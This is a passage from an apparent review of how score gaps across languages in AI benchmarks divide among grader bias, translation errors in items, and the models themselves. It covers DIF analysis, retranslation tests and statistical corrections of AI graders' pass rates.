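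The two results are compatible. Yin's graders compared two good answers with the same content and could declare a tie, while the other graders had to choose between a right answer and a wrong one. A slight preference for English may affect a choice only when the grader is unsure which answer is right. Chinese also has far more text online than Swahili or Yoruba, so a study of Chinese alone cannot show how graders treat less common languages.

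### Similar instructions, different answers

Chung and Freienthal controlled how the answers were produced instead of translating them. Six AI models wrote customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, using the same settings in each language, such as industry and type of problem. GPT-5 mini graded 100 dialogues from each model in each language. They reasoned that if only the language varied, the six models should keep the same ranking, and a change in ranking would suggest that the grader was the cause.

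The rankings for grammar, readability and fluency were similar in all three languages. For coherence, the rank correlations were near zero or negative, such as −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. The paper concludes that AI graders cannot assess coherence reliably across languages without recalibration.

The paper's table of average scores does not support this conclusion. The six models rank in almost the same order by average coherence in all three languages. Only GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 swap places between Estonian and Finnish, and their scores differ by at most 0.02 points in each language. The near-zero correlations cannot come from these averages, so the finding needs checking before anyone relies on it.

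This design also leaves more possible explanations for a score gap than grading translated answers does. The average grammar score was 2.22 in Estonian but 2.65 in Finnish and 2.67 in Hungarian. GPT-5 mini may grade Estonian more strictly, or the six models may write worse Estonian. Three native speakers read 100 of the Estonian dialogues and found them mostly coherent but unnatural, with phrases that seemed translated from English. Nobody did the same for Finnish or Hungarian, so there are no human judgments to compare across the three languages.

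When Chung and Freienthal translated the grading instructions into Estonian, the scores changed by less than 0.05 points. The language of the instructions made little difference, at least for this grader and language. This helps in interpreting the other studies.

### Why the directions differ

The table puts the experiments with parallel answers side by side.

| Study | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
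| Zhou and colleagues | Score the worse answers | Higher scores in languages with less text online |
| Son and colleagues | Score good and scrambled texts | Good texts lower and scrambled ones higher in such languages |
| Fu and Liu | Score correct answers | Verdicts vary by language, and errors can only lower scores |
| Yin | Choose within a language | Less accurate in Chinese than in English |
| *Fairness or Fluency?* | Choose within a language | Least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba |
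| *Fairness or Fluency?* | Choose between languages | English usually preferred if the question is in English |
| Yin | Choose between two versions of one answer | Mostly ties, otherwise more often Chinese |

Much of this would follow if graders understood some languages less well. Suppose a grader scores good answers 4.6 and bad answers 1.8 when it understands them, and scores any answer it doesn't understand 3.4. It understands every answer in English, but in another language it doesn't understand 40% of the answers, good and bad alike. Good answers in that language then average 4.12 and bad ones 2.44. A study of only bad answers would find the grader 0.64 points too lenient in that language, while a study of only good answers would find it 0.48 points too strict.

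The same grader would also choose less accurately between two answers in that language, because it often would not understand either one. When comparing an English answer with one in that language, it would have a clear impression of the English answer and a vague one of the other. If it rewards clarity, it will tend to choose the English answer, even though it scores weak answers in the other language generously when it sees them alone.

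This explanation is plausible, but none of the studies tested it with the same graders and answers in all three tasks. It also does not explain why already high chat scores rose further in Hindi. For now, an evaluator cannot apply a correction from one task to another. If a grader prefers English in direct comparisons, adding points to its Swahili scores could worsen an existing leniency towards Swahili.

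### Did the translation change the answer?

A Hindi answer might score higher because it really is better than the English original. Zhou and colleagues say that professional translators produced their material, but Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), who created it, report in *M-RewardBench* that they used Google Translate. Human reviewers then removed items with several translation errors or with English concepts that do not translate well.

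Gureja and colleagues also asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish which of two translated answers was better. After the reviewers had refined the material, the speakers agreed with the original English preference in 94% to 98% of cases, so translation rarely reversed the order of two answers. But translation could have changed the quality of both answers, for example by making them equally clumsy, without changing which one was better. Neither this check nor pairwise accuracy would detect that.

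Part of the graders' lower accuracy in languages other than English may be due to poor translation. When Gureja and colleagues replaced a weaker translation system with Google Translate, the graders' pairwise accuracy rose by 1 to 3 percentage points.

Translation is a weaker explanation for the higher scores. Machine translation is usually worse in languages with less text online, so answers in those languages should deserve lower scores, which would make the graders more lenient than they appear. However, these were the worse answers in each pair, and translation may have improved some of them by correcting bad grammar or garbling a harmful answer until it was useless. The difference between originals and translations also cannot explain all of the score gaps, because the Hindi and Italian versions were both translations and scored half a point apart.

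The scrambled reading tests avoid most of this doubt. Human translators worked on them, and no translation would turn a question about the wrong passage into a good one, so when a grader gives such a test 5 out of 5 in Amharic, the error comes from the grader rather than the translation. The result from Son and colleagues is therefore the firmest evidence that some graders judge the same content differently in different languages, although their graders date from 2024 or earlier and the texts are far simpler than most answers that evaluators need to grade.

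Yin faced the opposite risk, that translation would correct mistakes in the original answers. If one answer in a pair is worse because of a small mistake and the translation fixes it, the stored verdict becomes wrong, and a grader that judges the new text correctly will seem inaccurate in Chinese. An automatic check for missing text and changed numbers flagged 19 of the 419 items. With those items removed, 9.1% to 13.8% of verdicts still changed. But the check counts numbers and characters, so it would miss a corrected argument or a repaired sentence.

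The reference answers Fu and Liu used can also be wrong for a translated problem. Their mathematics problems come from MGSM, where Peter and colleagues found translation errors such as the one in the German glasses problem. A grader that reads the German correctly should reject the stored answer to that problem, but this counts as inconsistency in the kappa.

A researcher could estimate the effect of translation by translating answers in both directions. Suppose that English answers gain 0.5 points when translated into Swahili, and that Swahili answers lose 0.3 when translated into English. If translation changes quality by the same amount both ways, the grader is 0.4 points more lenient in Swahili, and translation adds 0.1 in either direction. Zhou and colleagues started only from English answers, as did Yin, so their results cannot separate the grader's leniency from the effect of translation.

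### Which languages do researchers check?

Bilingual people could settle many of these questions by scoring a sample of the same answers. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews how often researchers make such checks. Its search of titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research, found 33 papers that used AI graders in multilingual settings or for languages with few resources.

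Of these papers, 23 compared the grader with human judgements or known correct labels in at least one language, two checked only the grader's consistency with itself, and eight made no direct check. Checking is fairly common, but often not in the languages where it would be most useful. One team built a grader of dialogue coherence for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English. Three of the eight papers without a check used their graders in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba.

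Of the 33 papers, 15 relied on graders from a single family of models, and 10 of those used only OpenAI's GPT models. Adding graders from a second family would reveal some of the leniency specific to one grader, but not the leniency towards Hindi and Hebrew that most of Zhou and colleagues' graders shared.

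## Does DIF analysis work when the test-takers are AI models?

A DIF analysis of AI models is a reasonable way to choose items for review, but a poor way to count the items a translation has spoiled. Evaluators have few models to test, many of those models are related, and a change of language affects the models as well as the items. But unlike school testing agencies, evaluators can retranslate a suspect item and give it to the same models again.

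### DIF in MGSM and Global MMLU

Dhar and colleagues used two translated benchmarks. They gave 102 AI models the 250 mathematics problems in MGSM, in 11 languages, and gave 103 models 400 multiple-choice questions from Global MMLU, in seven languages and six subject areas. All the models were openly available, had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and came from the top of a public leaderboard, so the study includes none of the largest commercial models.

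They fitted a separate Rasch model in each language and then compared each item's difficulty with its difficulty in English. On MGSM, an average of 48.3% of the tested items showed significant DIF, from 34% in the least affected language to 63% in Swahili and Telugu. The average shift was 1.14 logits in one direction or the other. On Global MMLU, 31.8% of the items showed DIF and the average shift was 1.50 logits, but Swahili accounts for much of this:

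| Language | Global MMLU items with DIF | Average shift, in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 21.0% | 1.05 |
| French | 22.4% | 1.12 |
| German | 25.3% | 1.33 |
| Chinese | 26.1% | 1.42 |
| Japanese | 26.6% | 1.41 |
| Swahili | 69.1% | 2.67 |

Without Swahili, the average share would be 24%. Across both benchmarks, the shifts change the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points on a typical tested item and 38 points on a flagged item.

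These are large effects, and chance explains only a small part of them. With about 100 independent models, the standard error of the difference between two difficulty estimates is about 0.3 logits for an item of medium difficulty. Random error alone would produce an average shift of about 0.25 logits, far less than the 1.14 on MGSM.

The results for subject areas are harder to interpret. Dhar and colleagues describe science questions as more stable across languages because their order of difficulty changes less. Yet questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics had the highest DIF rate of the six areas, 45%, against 24% in the humanities. These findings can both be true if the science questions vary more in difficulty, because many of them could then shift by a logit without changing the order. Evaluators deciding which questions to recheck should therefore use the shifts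 in difficulty rather than the order.

Even with this much DIF, a subset of the items can rank the models well. Dhar and colleagues selected half of the MGSM items by their Rasch difficulty in one language. The models' scores on those items in another language had a median rank correlation of 0.95 with their scores on the full test in that language, but random halves of the test did about as well.

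### Anchors with steady ranks

To put two languages on one scale, Dhar and colleagues ranked the items by difficulty in each language and calculated how much each item's rank varied. They used the quarter of the items whose ranks varied least as anchors, which on MGSM gave 63 anchors and left 187 items to test. The anchors' average shift in difficulty between English and Swahili counts as the general effect of the language, and any further shift in a tested item counts as DIF.

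This assumes that an item with a steady rank has also kept its difficulty relative to the other items, but rank is only a rough guide to relative difficulty. If 250 items spread over five logits, they lie 0.02 logits apart on average, so a shift of 0.3 logits moves a typical item about 15 places. But if the hardest item is one logit harder than the next, it can become 0.9 logits easier and still be the hardest. The rule therefore tends to select very easy and very hard items as anchors, and the difficulties of these items are estimated least precisely.

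Dhar and colleagues conclude that the instability affects particular items rather than a whole language. Their analysis supports the claim about particular items, but it can't rule out a language-wide effect, because the anchors would absorb it.

The reported percentages also exclude the anchor items. If no anchor item has DIF, the flagged items make up 36% of all MGSM items rather than the reported 48%.

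### Why PISA's figures are not comparable

Dhar and colleagues' results for the AI benchmarks aren't directly comparable with PISA's, because the two use different criteria to flag items. The benchmarks look much worse than PISA 2022, where most language groups kept the international parameters for more than 85% of the mathematics items. But PISA flags an item when its RMSD is above 0.12, regardless of statistical significance, while Dhar and colleagues flag any statistically significant shift, however small. They test significance with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the flagged items.

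*Comparing Weighted RMSD, Weighted MD, Infit, and Outfit Item Fit Statistics* (2025) derives a formula that helps to compare the two rules. For an item with a slope of 1, in a group whose abilities have a standard deviation of 1 logit:

RMSD ≈ 0.206 × shift in logits × e^(−0.102 × (average ability − difficulty)²)

For an item whose difficulty equals the group's average ability, a shift of about 0.58 logits reaches PISA's threshold. For an item 2 logits easier or harder, the shift must be about 0.88 logits. A rough calculation suggests that a shift in the AI study had to be about 0.7 logits to be significant on an item of medium difficulty, and about 1.4 logits on an item that 95% of the models answered correctly. The AI study's rule was therefore often stricter than PISA's, so leniency does not explain its high rates.

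A more important difference is that PISA compares a language group with parameters estimated from all groups together, while the AI study compares each language with English. If an item's difficulty in each language varied around the international average with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, about 23% of items in a given language would lie more than 0.6 logits from the average. About 40% would differ by more than 0.6 logits from their English version, because the difficulty of the English version varies too.

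Using PISA's rule for AI models would not make the figures comparable either, because random error raises the RMSD in small samples. If 100 models are split into five ability groups of 20, and about half of each group answers an item correctly, chance alone gives an RMSD of about 0.11. Many items without DIF would then exceed the threshold. PISA's items have also passed several rounds of review and a field trial, so they should have a lower rate of DIF.

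### A hundred related test-takers

The standard errors in a DIF analysis assume that each test-taker provides independent evidence about an item. AI models often learn from the same texts, and many are modified versions of the same base model, so one misunderstanding can appear in many of them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this for nine AI graders, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent graders:

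effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

The result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine graders were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

Part of that correlation arises because some items are hard for everyone. A Rasch model already accounts for this, so a DIF analysis is affected only by the correlation that remains after controlling for ability and difficulty. Suppose that 100 models belong to 20 families of five, and that this remaining correlation is 0.3 within a family and zero between families. Each family then counts as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 2.3 independent models, so the 100 models count as about 45. The true standard errors are almost 1.5 times the calculated ones, and a shift calculated to be 2.3 standard errors from zero is only about 1.5 away. Dhar and colleagues make no such correction,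 so some of their flagged items are probably false alarms.

Removing near-duplicate models helps a little. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, selected 114 models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers that correlated at 0.8 or more. The highest remaining correlation was 0.78, so the selection still contained some closely related models. An evaluator could also estimate the standard errors by resampling whole families of models instead of individual models.

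Company names are an imperfect guide to these families. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models personality and attitude questionnaires in Chinese and English. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave very similar answers, but the answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and its Lite version clearly differed. These results show why it is better to measure the similarity between models than to assume it, although the questionnaires were not ability tests.

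Running the same models more often doesn't solve the problem. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating repeated answers from one model as separate participants inflates the sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow. If an analyst runs 100 models ten times each and counts 1,000 test-takers, the standard errors can be too small by a factor of about 3.

Evaluators can get more information from each model by using the probability it assigns to the right answer. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.95 and another that gives it 0.55 would both normally count as correct, although the second was much less certain. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, combine such probabilities with ordinary right-or-wrong results in one statistical model. In their simulations, adding test-takers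 with probabilities improved the estimates of item parameters more than adding the same number with only right-or-wrong results. However, some companies don't disclose these probabilities, and models that reason before answering may have no directly comparable figure. Using probabilities also doesn't make related models independent.

### Which models does the result describe?

PISA samples 15-year-olds from a defined population, so DIF in PISA describes how an item works for a country's pupils. AI models have no comparable population. As Takayama and Shimizu point out, the set of available models keeps changing and is not a random sample. A DIF rate therefore describes the models in the study and can change when newer models replace them.

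Results on MGSM show how much the choice of models matters. Dhar and colleagues flagged 63% of the 187 items they tested in Swahili, or about 118. But when Peter and colleagues gave GPT-5 the original 250 Swahili questions, it answered 95.2% correctly, missing only 12. Even if all 12 were among the flagged items, GPT-5 answered at least 106 of the flagged items correctly. It is therefore very unlikely that most of them are so badly translated that the expected answer is wrong. Some may have become relatively easier in Swahili, and others may contain clumsy sentences that only a strong model can understand.

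Evaluators can't assume that DIF found with small models also applies to a large commercial model. A DIF analysis with only the strongest models would have little variation to analyse, because they answer almost every MGSM question correctly.

### Ability, reading and unequal slopes

DIF analysis also assumes that the items measure one ability. For AI models, this is doubtful even in English. Land and Bikel estimated a separate ability for each model on each part of seven benchmarks. Reward models' abilities on particular parts usually differed from their own average by 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. They did relatively well at choosing the answer that people prefer and relatively badly on factual multiple-choice questions.

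A translated mathematics problem also tests how well the model reads the new language. Suppose two problems require the same calculation, but one is a single sentence and the other a long story. When both are translated into Swahili, a model that reads Swahili poorly will lose more on the story, and that item will show DIF even if the translation is perfect. An evaluator who wants to know how well the model serves Swahili speakers should keep the item, since those users need the model to understand their questions. If the aim is to compare mathematical reasoning alone, the item is misleading.

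Evaluators face the same difficulty when they compare prompts. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 dissertation from the University of Washington, treats prompt formats as the groups in a DIF analysis. It notes that a prompt can change both the difficulty of a task and the capability of the model, a complication absent from traditional DIF analysis. In data from five models and 6,005 prompt formats, scores depended strongly on the prompt, but only a small set of tasks shifted unusually compared with the rest.

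A general loss of ability can also look like DIF if some items have steeper slopes, meaning they separate strong from weak models more sharply. Suppose a group of models loses 2 logits of ability in Swahili and no item changes. The log-odds of a correct answer fall by 2 on an item with a slope of 1, by 3 on an item with a slope of 1.5, and by 1 on an item with a slope of 0.5. If the anchors have a slope of 1, a Rasch analysis will make the steeper item look 1 logit harder and the flatter item 1 logit easier, although neither has DIF.

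Dhar and colleagues used the Rasch model for their DIF analysis, although a model with unequal slopes fitted the data better in every language and subject area they analysed. This choice probably affects the results for Swahili and Telugu. The error it causes grows with the loss of ability, so languages that the AI models know badly would show more false DIF. Dhar and colleagues attribute the high DIF rates in these two languages to translation, but the data fit either explanation.

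Allowing for unequal slopes is hard because the slopes seem to change with the language. On MGSM, slopes in two languages had an average rank correlation of only 0.10. When Dhar and colleagues split the models into two random halves and estimated the slopes in each half within one language, the correlation was 0.61, so random error can't fully explain the 0.10. However, the two halves may contain related models, which would make 0.61 too high.

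If the results are even roughly right, they are a problem for studies such as *The Masked Advantage*, which assume that an item is equally difficult in every language. Shifts in the difficulty of individual items may largely average out over a long test, but a general increase would not.

### Questions that leaked in English

A question that a model has memorized only in English will look harder in every other language, and DIF analysis cannot distinguish this from a difficult translation. One check would be to use German instead of English as the reference language. If an item shows DIF between English and every other language, but not between German and Swahili, the cause is probably something about the English version, such as a leaked answer or a mistake that the translators corrected.

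Memorization can't have had a large effect on the gap for the strongest models that Peter and colleagues tested on MGSM. After the questions and the scoring program were corrected, GPT-5's scores in all 11 languages were within 1.6 percentage points of each other. Weaker models could still benefit from memorization, because they can miss more questions in other languages.

Wrong answer keys can help reveal memorization. Land and Bikel examined items whose stored answer was probably wrong. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of these answers, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the items in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks. The same idea could work for translations. The German text of the glasses problem implies a different answer from the English original, so a model that gives the English answer to the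 German version has either guessed what the author meant or remembered the original.

### Retranslation as an experiment

An evaluator can give the same model every language version of a test, which removes some of the noise that comes from comparing different groups of people. Suppose 102 models take an item in English and Swahili. 55 models get both versions right, 25 get both wrong, 17 get only the English version right and 5 get only the Swahili version right. An analysis that treats the two sets of answers as coming from different test-takers gives a drop in accuracy from English to Swahili of 1.8 standard errors, which is not significant. A paired test, which uses only the 22 models whose results differed between versions, gives a significant drop of 2.6 standard errors.

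Repeated runs show how reliable one model's result is. If a model solves a problem in 16 of 20 runs in English and 8 of 20 in Swahili, the difference is unlikely to be luck. Evaluators can then change the translation and run the model again. If it now succeeds in 15 of 20 runs, the new wording must have helped, because the model, the scoring program and the underlying problem have not changed.

Peter and colleagues did something similar for all of MGSM. When most of the strong models failed a translated question, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate it again, used Gemini to check that the relevant facts were still there, and tested the models on the new version. If the models still failed, the researchers repeated the process or rewrote the original question. The table shows each model's average gap to English over the ten other languages, all scored with the improved program.

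| Model | Gap with original questions | Gap with corrected questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.9 points | 0.4 points |
| GPT OSS 20B | 8.5 points | 3.8 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.3 points | 6.8 points |

The corrections removed nearly all of GPT-5's gap but only about a quarter of Gemma 3 12B's. Gemma is also within the size limit that Dhar and colleagues set. For models like it, repairing the questions that strong models fail leaves most of the MGSM gap in place.

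The procedure may somewhat exaggerate the benefit of retranslation. A team that keeps retranslating a question until the models solve it will sometimes succeed by luck. If the strong models have an even chance of passing a sound but difficult question, 88% of such questions will pass within three attempts. Peter and colleagues also reworded 22 of the 250 originals, so some questions became clearer in English. To separate these effects, an evaluator could rerun the old translation alongside the new one and retranslate a random sample of unflagged questions. If the unflagged questions improve just as much, the new translator simply writes more clearly than the old one.

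An easier test is to translate the question back. *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks* (2024) proposes this for MMLU questions that a model answers correctly in English but not in Spanish. If the model also fails when the Spanish question is translated back into English, the translation is probably at fault. If it succeeds, the Spanish text probably kept the necessary information, and the model's Spanish is more likely the problem. This isn't conclusive because the return translation can introduce a new error or repair an old one.

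Without such an experiment, the effect of translation errors is harder to establish. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to mark errors in machine translations of MMLU and two other benchmarks into official EU languages. The eight models tested scored 6 to 8 percentage points lower on translations with marked errors than on those without, after accounting for whether the model had solved the English question. GPT-5.2, the best marker, found errors in 63% of the translations, which implies an overall loss of about 4 points.

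This is a correlation, and sentences that are hard to translate may also be hard to understand even when translated well. In the 225 texts that professional translators checked, GPT-5.2 found only 44% of the errors they marked. Missed errors would tend to make the measured effect too small.

Thellmann and colleagues also report that removing the effect of translation errors would hardly change the ranking of the AI models, and suggest that the errors lower every model's score by nearly the same amount. The stable ranking follows largely from their statistical assumption that translation errors have the same effect on every model, which they represent with a single shared term. Testing whether the errors affect weak models more would require a separate term for each model, or retranslated questions.

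### What reviewers find in flagged items

A flag is useful if flagged items contain more errors than unflagged ones. Dhar and colleagues recommend auditing items with DIF, but they don't report having bilingual readers check the items they flagged. Other teams have compared flags with expert judgements, mostly using flags based on odd patterns within one language.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, look for questions that otherwise strong models tend to get wrong. They applied this method to nine benchmarks, including several parts of the English MMLU, and asked experts to check the 50 most suspicious questions in each. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of these questions had a real flaw. One benchmark consisted of Thai exams, which a native speaker reviewed. One question asked how many nouns a passage contained.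 The right answer was seven, but none of the options was correct, probably because a scanning program had misread the Thai numeral 7 as a 3.

The flags became more accurate as the number and variety of models increased. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. They also found that a flag may reflect a fault in the scoring program rather than in the question. About 30 of the first 100 problems in GSM8K, the English source of MGSM, had a defect, and in 93% of those cases the scoring program had rejected correct answers in an unexpected format.

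Land and Bikel use a related method. Their model gives each item a floor and a ceiling:

chance of agreeing with the stored answer = floor + (ceiling − floor) × S

Here S rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases. They fit the statistical model once with the ceiling at 1, so that the strongest AIs agree with the stored answer, and once with the ceiling at 0, so that the strongest AIs reject it. If the second version fits better, they flag the item. The German glasses problem could produce this pattern, because an AI has to read the German well to arrive at the answer that the scoring program rejects.

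Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong stored answer or no clearly best one, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. This comparison is stronger evidence than a count of errors among flagged items alone. But GPT-5.4 made the final judgements, using the opinions of several other strong models, so these figures partly measure agreement among AI models.

Evaluators could apply both methods separately to each language version. An item that looks suspicious in Swahili but not in English would then be a candidate for retranslation. This check needs no anchors between languages, because it compares models only with other models in the same language. It would miss a mistranslation that makes every model fail, since strong and weak models would then give equally wrong answers. Those items are easy to find by listing the questions that all models fail.

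*IndicDBBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models turn questions in Indian languages into database queries, has the best-designed check of translations. COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, flagged 408 translations. The researchers mixed these with 200 randomly chosen unflagged translations per language. Two native speakers judged each translation without knowing which were flagged, and a third reviewer settled disagreements. They found that 37.7% of the flagged translations differed in meaning from the original, 7.3 times the rate among the unflagged ones.

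That makes the flags useful, but about 5% of the unflagged translations had also changed in meaning. If the measure flags 50 of 1,000 translations, reviewers who read only those 50 will find about 19 errors and miss about 49 in the rest. They also need to check a random sample of the unflagged translations to estimate how many errors remain.

*Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic language model, used a simpler filter on 15 sets of benchmark questions. Several leading AI models reviewed only the items that at least one strong model had answered incorrectly. A wrong answer was a reason to review an item but not enough to remove it. The filter removed 3,634 of 69,168 items (5.3%), ranging from 0.6% on a test of cultural knowledge to 18.2% on a medical one.

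The result for Icelandic was much worse. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that human reviewers considered fewer than 10% of the sampled items from the Icelandic MMLU valid, although the sample was small and agreement between the reviewers was doubtful. In one machine-translated item from the benchmarks they reviewed, the country Turkey was translated as the bird. The reviewers also counted language mistakes that may not change the answer, so their figure and the 5.3% from the Arabic audit measure different things.

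None of these audits shows how often a DIF flag in a translated benchmark points to a translation error. MGSM would be a good benchmark for measuring this, because Peter and colleagues have published their corrected questions. If the items that Dhar and colleagues flagged in a language were corrected much more often than the other tested items, the flags are detecting translation errors. If the rates are similar, the flags mostly reflect something else, such as unequal slopes or the reading ability of small models.

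## How can an evaluator divide a gap among grader, item and model?

An evaluator can divide a score gap by changing one thing at a time: the language of a fixed answer, then the person or program that scores it, then the wording of the question. For a gap between English and Swahili, the steps are:

1. Translate a fixed set of English answers into Swahili and have the AI grader score both versions.
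2. Translate the model's own Swahili answers into English and have the grader score both versions.
3. Have bilingual people score a random sample of answers in each language without seeing the grader's verdicts, and use their scores to correct the pass rates.
4. Screen the items for DIF, retranslate the faulty ones and run the model again.
5. Attribute the remaining gap to the model.

In the earlier example, a model's answers pass 80% of the time in English and 70% in Swahili. Suppose now that the AI grader passes 95% of good answers in both languages, but fails 90% of bad answers in English and only 60% in Swahili. The evaluator does not know the grader's rates and has to estimate them.

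### The same answers in two languages

Step 1 works best with English answers of known quality. If experts have judged 100 answers good and 100 bad, this grader will pass about 95 of the good ones in either language. It will pass about 10 of the bad ones in English and 40 in Swahili. This comparison doesn't involve the model under test, so the difference comes from the grader or from the translation of the answers. Scoring good and bad answers separately also shows that the grader's pass rate is higher in Swahili only for bad answers.

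English answers translated into Swahili may not contain the mistakes that the model makes when it writes in Swahili, so step 2 uses the model's own Swahili answers and translates them into English. If the translations are perfect, the grader will pass 70% of the originals but only 56% of the translations, because it catches more of the bad answers in English.

If translation changes the quality of the answers, it distorts the results of the two steps in opposite directions, so the grader's true leniency towards Swahili lies between them.

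In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) asked eleven AI models in eight languages about government actions that restrict people's rights. A program translated the non-English answers into English, and GPT-4.1 then rated how strongly each answer supported the action. Support for restrictions was greater in Chinese and Hindi than in English. Because GPT-4.1 graded only English text, this and the other differences they found could not come from how it grades different languages, but they could still come from translation errors. Samway and colleagues checked the translated questions by translating them back, and advise extra caution about Zulu.

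Translating an answer into English also removes any faults in its Swahili grammar and style, so Step 2 suits tests of facts or reasoning better than tests of writing.

### A blind sample in each language

Steps 1 and 2 can reveal a problem with the grader, but human scores for the model's own answers are the best basis for correcting it. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the grading method can change a gap. Ten small open models answered multiple-choice questions in six languages, with M-Prometheus-14B as the AI grader. The models were 3.8 percentage points more accurate on English questions than on Hindi ones according to the grader, but 19.8 points more accurate when a program compared the chosen letter with the answer key.

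A blind check had revealed the problem. The researchers scored a sample of answers themselves, without seeing the grader's verdicts or the models' names, and finalized their scores before comparing them with the grader's. They passed 38% of the multiple-choice answers, while the AI grader passed 66%. The grader rejected only 53% of the answers they considered wrong.

On another of their tests, which had short written answers, the same grader was too strict when the models had to reply in Hindi. Its pass rate was 14 percentage points lower than the reviewer's in Hindi but equal to the reviewer's in English and Korean. With about 50 answers per language, each of these differences is uncertain by about 10 points. An evaluator should still measure a grader's errors separately for each kind of task and each language.

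Checking a grader in one language does not show how it behaves in another. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety test for AI models that use software tools, compared its AI grader with a native speaker on 83 Portuguese answers but made no such check in Hindi or Mandarin. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), a study of misinformation, AI graders typically agreed with people on more than 85% of answers, but agreement was lower and more variable in Igbo.

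The scorers should also record the language of each answer. In the sample Yeom and colleagues checked, only 61% of answers were fully in the requested language. If a model often answers Swahili questions in English, its "Swahili" score partly reflects how the grader treats English answers.

### Correcting a pass rate

A grader's sensitivity is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. The observed pass rate combines correctly passed good answers with wrongly passed bad ones:

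observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for AI graders. In the constructed case, it gives

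English: (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.70 / 0.85 = 82.4%

Swahili: (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.55 = 54.5%

The corrected gap is 27.8 points, nearly three times the observed 10.

The evaluator has only estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and their errors carry over into the result. Lee and colleagues give this formula for the variance of a corrected rate:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

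Here p is the observed pass rate on n answers that only the AI grader scored, and t is the corrected rate. The double-scored sample contains m₀ answers that people judged bad and m₁ that they judged good.

Suppose that in each language the AI grader alone scores 1,000 answers, and both the grader and people score another 200. A typical sample of 200 contains about 165 good and 35 bad answers in English, and 109 good and 91 bad ones in Swahili. The standard errors of the corrected scores are 2.5 points in English and 5.4 in Swahili, and that of the gap is 5.9. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected gap runs from 16 to 39 points. The interval for the uncorrected gap, from 6 to 14 points, is much narrower but does not contain the true value.

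This calculation assumes that each answer belongs to a different item. If there are several answers per item, or the same items appear in both languages, the evaluator can resample whole items many times and recalculate the gap each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares scientists' reviews of research papers with AI-written ones, estimates uncertainty this way, resampling whole papers 10,000 times and redrawing the grader's sensitivity and specificity each time.

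A sample can also give the wrong error rates if the evaluator selects answers by the grader's verdict. Suppose people score 100 Swahili answers that the AI grader passed and 100 that it failed. About 74 of the passed answers and 9 of the failed ones are good. The sample gives a sensitivity of 74/83, or 89%, and a specificity of 91/117, or 78%, although the true figures are 95% and 60%. With the sample's figures, the correction estimates the true pass rate at 71%. *Lumen-bench* drew its human-scored sample from groups based on the grader's verdicts, and warns that figures from this sample do not describe the full set of answers.

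Weighting each group by its share of all answers solves the problem. The grader passes 70% of all Swahili answers and fails 30%, so the estimated true rate is 0.7 × 74% + 0.3 × 9%, which is again 54.5%.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference offers another way to correct the pass rate, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as combining a small labelled sample with predictions for a large unlabelled one, and cites a growing number of uses in AI evaluation. In its simplest form, the evaluator measures how far the AI grader's average is from the human average on the double-scored answers, and subtracts that difference from the AI grader's average on the rest:

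estimated true rate = AI pass rate on the other answers − (AI pass rate − human pass rate on the double-scored answers)

If the AI grader passes 144 of the 200 double-scored Swahili answers and people pass 112, the AI grader's pass rate is 72% − 56% = 16 points higher. If it passes 70% of the other 1,000 answers, subtracting those 16 points gives an estimated human pass rate of 54%. The method also works for scores from 1 to 5, because it uses only averages.

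A refined version, PPI++, decides how much to rely on the AI grader:

estimated true rate = human pass rate on the double-scored answers + weight × (AI pass rate on the other answers − AI pass rate on the double-scored answers)

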